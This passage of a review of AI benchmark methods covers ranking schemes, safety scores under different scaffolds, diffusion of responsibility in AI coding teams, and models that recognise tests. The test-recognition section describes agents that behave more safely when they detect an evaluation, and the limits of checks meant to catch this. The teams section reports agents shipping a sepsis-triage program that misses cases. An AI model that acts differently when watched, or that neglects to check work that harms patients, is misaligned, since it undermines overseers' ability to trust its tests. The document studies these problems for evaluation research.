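The copy again puts B ahead in the plain average, but it doesn't change the Nash average, because the original and the copy share the original's old weight of 4/7. If the copy is inexact and every agent scores 0.01 lower on it than on the original, the copy gets the full weight of 4/7, and A and B still tie. Adding a second agent identical to A doesn't change the task weights either, because the two agents share A's probability of 1/7.

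Although Nash averaging protects against copies, it often produces a tie among the leaders, as it does with A and B, because it gives the same score to every agent that the agent player might pick. It also gives more weight to tasks on which the best agents do badly, whatever the reason. If a faulty grader gave every agent a zero on some task, that task would get all the weight, and every agent would tie at zero. The weights also come from the opponent in an imagined game, so they may have little to do with the work people want done.

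Later work extended the idea beyond contests between two opposed players. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a rating for games with any number of players, whose interests may partly coincide, and copies still have no effect on the ratings. *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) addresses leaderboards where users submit their own questions and vote on the answers. Those leaderboards commonly use Elo ratings, which come from chess, and submitting many similar questions can raise the ratings of models that answer them well. The paper proposes a game with three players instead, in which one player picks a question and the other two pick models.

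### Diverse benchmarks and stable rankings

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare an index to an election in which tasks are the voters and models are the candidates. Some indices average the scores, while others use only each task's ranking of the models. Arrow's theorem, a result about voting from 1951, applies to the second kind. With three or more models, no method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

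- It gives an overall ranking whatever the rankings on the individual tasks.
- If one model beats another on every task, it also ranks higher overall.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.
- No single task always determines the overall ranking.

Common methods usually violate the third condition. Suppose an index ranks models by their average rank across five tasks, and model P beats model Q on three tasks and loses to it on two. P is ahead, with an average rank of 1.4 to Q's 1.6. Now add a third model, R, which comes last on the first three tasks and second on the other two. P's average rank becomes 1.8 while Q's stays at 1.6, so Q moves ahead of P even though neither model's performance has changed.

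| Models in the index | P's average rank | Q's average rank | R's average rank | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 1.4 | 1.6 | – | P |
| P, Q and R | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 | Q |

Adding R puts Q first, even though R wins nothing and no result for P or Q has changed. Averaging the scores themselves avoids this, because R's scores don't affect the other averages, but it makes the ranking depend on the scale of each task. The ECI has no fixed scale for each task, but other models can affect its rankings, as K's results determined how J compared with L.

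Zhang and Hardt measured how much such irrelevant changes affect seven existing benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. They also measured each benchmark's diversity, meaning how much the order of the models differs from task to task. The more diverse a benchmark was, the more its overall ranking changed when they added weak models or rescaled tasks.

This is a pattern in the benchmarks they studied and does not follow from Arrow's theorem alone, but it has a simple explanation. If all the tasks rank the models identically, every sensible method gives the same order, but one task would have been enough. Tasks that disagree add information about the models, but they also make the overall order depend on how the index combines them. Adding work like Epoch's to an index would therefore make it more informative about Fable and Astra, but would also make their order more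 sensitive to the weights.

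## Safety benchmarks under different scaffolds and question formats

Benchmark scores also inform decisions about whether a model is safe to release. Most of these scores come from giving the model questions directly, although customers often run it inside a scaffold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether safety scores stay the same when a model runs inside a scaffold. Two of three scaffolds barely changed the average score, but some models' scores changed a lot, in opposite directions. Rewriting the questions in another format changed scores by up to 20 points.

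### How each scaffold passes on a question

Gringras put 2,617 questions to six models in four different ways, and analysed 60,112 answers after exclusions. He registered his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. The questions come from four benchmarks:

- BBQ (800 questions) tests for social bias. Some of its passages don't contain the answer, and the unbiased choice is then "unknown".
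- TruthfulQA (817) tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.
- XSTest and OR-Bench (500 together) test whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones that look harmful.
- A set of sycophancy questions (500) tests whether a model agrees with users just to please them.

With direct access, the model gets the question and any answer options in a single call. The ReAct scaffold lets it alternate between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, and the first copy may then revise it once. In both scaffolds, the model sees the whole question throughout.

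In map-reduce, the model first splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls ("workers") answer one each, and a final call combines their answers. Unlike the final call, the workers don't see the original question or its answer options. For a BBQ question, one worker might analyse the passage and another might say who was at fault, without knowing that "unknown" was an available answer. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found signs of answer options in 75 of the original questions but in only 8 of 423 worker prompts.

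### The average effect of each scaffold

The table shows the share of safe answers with direct access and the change in percentage points under each scaffold. The changes for individual benchmarks cover only questions scored both with direct access and under the scaffold.

| Benchmark | Direct access | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 90.8% | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5% | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
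| XSTest and OR-Bench | 74.5% | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | 33.8% | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| **All four** | **75.9%** | **−0.8** | **−0.8** | **−7.3** |

Map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The other two scaffolds stayed within 2 points of direct access, a margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. But the multi-agent average combines a loss on BBQ with a gain on TruthfulQA. The multi-agent scaffold includes a critic instructed to look for bias, among other faults. Accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on BBQ passages that don't contain the answer, but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on those that do.

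A further experiment suggests that the instructions inside a scaffold matter more than the number of calls. With four calls and mild instructions, every model's BBQ accuracy stayed within 4 points of its starting level. With four calls and insistent warnings about bias, accuracy fell by between 2.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6) and 22 points (Mistral Large 2).

Gringras restored the missing options to the workers' prompts on 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions to see how much of the map-reduce loss their absence had caused. Opus 4.6 answered 189 safely with direct access, 157 under map-reduce, and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored. Three other models recovered between 40% and 66% of their losses, but Llama 4 recovered none. The new prompts also told workers to consider the options, and that instruction may have helped too. Much of the loss on these two benchmarks therefore seems to come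 from workers answering a different question. This is a problem for anyone deploying the scaffold, but it doesn't show that the models' values changed.

Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested. Excluding Opus's results shrinks the map-reduce loss from 7.3 to 5.6 points, which is still highly significant, but the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer significant. The main result doesn't depend on Opus, but Opus's scores are less certain. Gringras argues that favouritism would have helped Opus under every scaffold, whereas it lost 15.5 points under map-reduce. However, if the software suited Opus best with direct access, that would have exaggerated the loss. Some of the loss also comes from answers that the software could not read and counted as unsafe. Excluding those answers reduces Opus's loss on the multiple-choice benchmarks from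 14.7 to 10.7 points.

### Opposite effects on different models

Map-reduce hardly changed the average sycophancy score (higher means less sycophancy), but it had large effects on two of the five models with valid results. Gringras excluded Gemini's results because a different version of Gemini had answered these questions by mistake.

| Model | Direct access | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
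| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

The five changes average about half a point because Opus's loss and Llama's gain nearly cancel. Opus drops from first place to third. The scaffold therefore has large agent-specific effects here, even though its uniform effect is close to zero.

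Rankings on the combined benchmarks change too. Llama 4 ranks last among the same five models with direct access but second under map-reduce. DeepSeek V3.2 leads Llama 4 by 3.2 points with direct access and trails it by 12.8 under map-reduce.

One possible explanation is that the sycophancy questions describe the user's opinions, and models sometimes copy these into the sub-questions. Opus did so for 50.4% of questions and Llama for 25.8%. When Opus copied the opinions, it avoided sycophancy 18.7% of the time, compared with 46.0% otherwise. But the questions where it copied them may have been harder to begin with, so this difference does not establish that copying caused the sycophancy.

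The choice of scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variance in Gringras's results, while the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. Both are average effects, which cancel out when all models take the same tests in the same scaffolds, so they have little bearing on rankings. Rankings depend on how much models differ overall (1.5% of the variance), whether they do unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks (1.9%), and how differently they respond to scaffolds (0.5%).

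Gringras also used generalizability theory to estimate how reliably the combined score ranks models across scaffolds and benchmarks. The coefficient is 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The interval is wide largely because the analysis covers only five models. The coefficient rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy questions and falls to 0.00 with the records Gringras excluded as faulty. The study therefore can't establish whether a combined safety score is reliable. Gringras's advice not to base a release decision on one is still reasonable, because such a decision needs positive evidence that the score is reliable.

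### Multiple-choice and open-ended questions

The loss of answer options led Gringras to test question format separately. He gave five models 220 questions, each with and without answer options. The set included two controls, the general knowledge test MMLU and factual questions about AI.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
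| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Models scored higher on the safety questions but lower on MMLU when they were given no answer options. Recognising a correct answer may be easier than producing one. On the safety questions, a list of options may make a model more likely to choose the answer that would please the user.

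Format also changed which model was least sycophantic. GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% with multiple choice, while Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% with open-ended questions. These scores come from 70 questions, each asked in two ways, so either lead could be partly chance, though the 30-point swing between formats is harder to explain by chance.

The main weakness of this comparison is that the scoring method changed along with the question format. Software extracted the multiple-choice answers, but another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the open-ended ones. If Gemini was lenient, the open-ended safety scores are too high. An audit of 30 open-ended BBQ answers found no leniency, but a language model did the audit too. Scores on the factual questions, which Gemini also scored, hardly differed between formats, but there were only ten of these questions, and the 95% interval for the difference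 runs from −16 to +15 points. The experiment therefore shows that testing the same questions in two ways can produce different model rankings, but it doesn't show that models behave more safely when they answer freely.

The rule for extracting an answer from a model's response can favour some models. Llama 4 often discusses several options before choosing one. In one experiment, counting the last option it named instead of the first raised its BBQ accuracy from 76.7% to 93.0%, while the change made little difference to the other models. In a comparison of two commercial scaffolds, the answer-extraction software sometimes misread the pronoun "I" as an answer letter. Correcting this error reduced the gap between the scaffolds from 48 points to 15.

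### Why a team can act less safely than one agent

In Gringras's multi-agent scaffold, both agents see the whole problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examines a team that divides the work. A manager splits a programming project into eight parts and gives each to a different coder, and the coders cannot message each other. The paper compares this team with a single agent that uses the same model and does the whole project. It covers five Claude models, typically with about 30 runs of each arrangement.

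In one project, the agents write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which is fatal in this scenario if missed. They are told to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so meeting the first goal means treating at least 27, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore cannot meet both goals and have to choose between them. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases that the program treats.

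The other project is a news recommender, where avoiding misinformation conflicts with attracting views. The table shows how far the single agent's safety score exceeded the team's.

| Model | Sepsis, lead in points | News, lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 3.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 16.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | 12.0 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 14.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 13.8 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one project and the smallest on the other. A safety test of a single agent therefore doesn't predict how a team using the same model will behave, and neither does a test of the team on a different project.

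Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the single agent's average lead from 24.1 points to 3.9, so they account for 84% of the gap. In the news project, they account for only 16%. The researchers observed these behaviours but did not control them, so the percentages don't prove what caused the gaps.

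Group chats and having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to give one coder authority over the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety specification. This raised the team's sepsis score by 31.8 points, more than enough to catch up with the single agent. In the news project it raised the score by 8.5 points, which was not enough to close the 12.4-point gap.

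The experiment covers only one company's models, and its safety score measures one side of a trade-off. A program that treated every patient would score 100% on safety, at a cost of $4,000 per patient. Teams struck a different balance from single agents and, judging from the transcripts, this often seems to have happened because nobody had checked the result.

### Agents that recognise a test

All these comparisons assume that an agent behaves in a test as it would in use. Suppose agent H refuses 90% of harmful requests everywhere. Agent G refuses 98% when it recognises a test and 70% otherwise. If G recognises 80% of the test questions, it refuses 92.4% of harmful requests in the test and ranks above H, although H is much safer in use. The test measured both agents' behaviour correctly, but only in an environment that G can tell apart from real use. Adding more questions of the same kind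 would not correct the ranking.

There is good evidence that models can distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used simple classifiers to look for this distinction in the internal activity of six models. Given one prompt of each kind, the best classifier for each model picked out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This result does not show that the models act on the difference. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often identify the precise purpose of alignment tests.

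The effect on behaviour is less clear. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that saying they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do. This is only partly reassuring, because a model might recognise a test without saying so. The same paper describes an outside evaluator declining to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

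Testers can look for signs of such behaviour in the answers. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They then checked for improbable patterns of answers and for large changes from a model's earlier results. Together, the checks caught 94% to 97% of the altered runs. But these models were following a simple instruction, and the experiment doesn't show that the checks would catch a model trained to evade them.

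### Safety scores and general capability

A model might also score higher on a safety benchmark simply because it is more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks it examined were strongly correlated with general capability. Truthfulness scores rose with capability, bias scores were only weakly related to it, and more capable models tended to do worse on sycophancy.

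Later studies have mostly found weaker links between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between models' safety and their general ratings. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test based on human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on harm, where a higher score is safer.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared about 20 models on tests of knowledge, practical tasks and safety. Knowledge scores had a rank correlation of +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). With about 40 models, the two safety correlations became −0.16 and +0.34. These shifts could be due to chance, but neither set of results suggests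 that safety scores merely repeat the capability ranking.

The correlation between safety scores and MMLU scores can also depend on how a safety benchmark counts errors. In R-Judge, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. The share of safe records that models identified correctly had a correlation of only +0.16 with their MMLU scores. Averaging their accuracy on safe and unsafe records raised the correlation to +0.71.

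R-Judge's official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that always answered "unsafe" would score

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} = 0.690$$

Wang and colleagues found that five of 21 real models scored lower than this, although all five could partly tell safe records from unsafe ones.

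Low capability can also look like safety. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. Of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks in the comparison, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score and the second-lowest score on the science test GPQA. Low capability may have helped it but cannot fully explain its AgentHarm score, because the model with the lowest GPQA score did poorly on AgentHarm.

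Even if safety scores measure something besides capability, they don't all measure the same thing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed results from 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance, whereas *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found 75% for capability benchmarks. Three factors together explained 77%. The researchers interpret them as strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context.

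Five of the eight benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard tests whether they answer harmless ones that look harmful. Models that did well on two of the main refusal benchmarks tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. An unweighted average of the eight can therefore give a higher score to a model that refuses more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones.

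Suppose a strict model scores 0.95 on each of the five refusal benchmarks and 0.40 on OR-Bench-Hard, while a more permissive model scores 0.85 and 0.80. The strict model leads 0.858 to 0.842 if all six benchmarks count equally, but the permissive model leads 0.825 to 0.675 if refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones each make up half the score.
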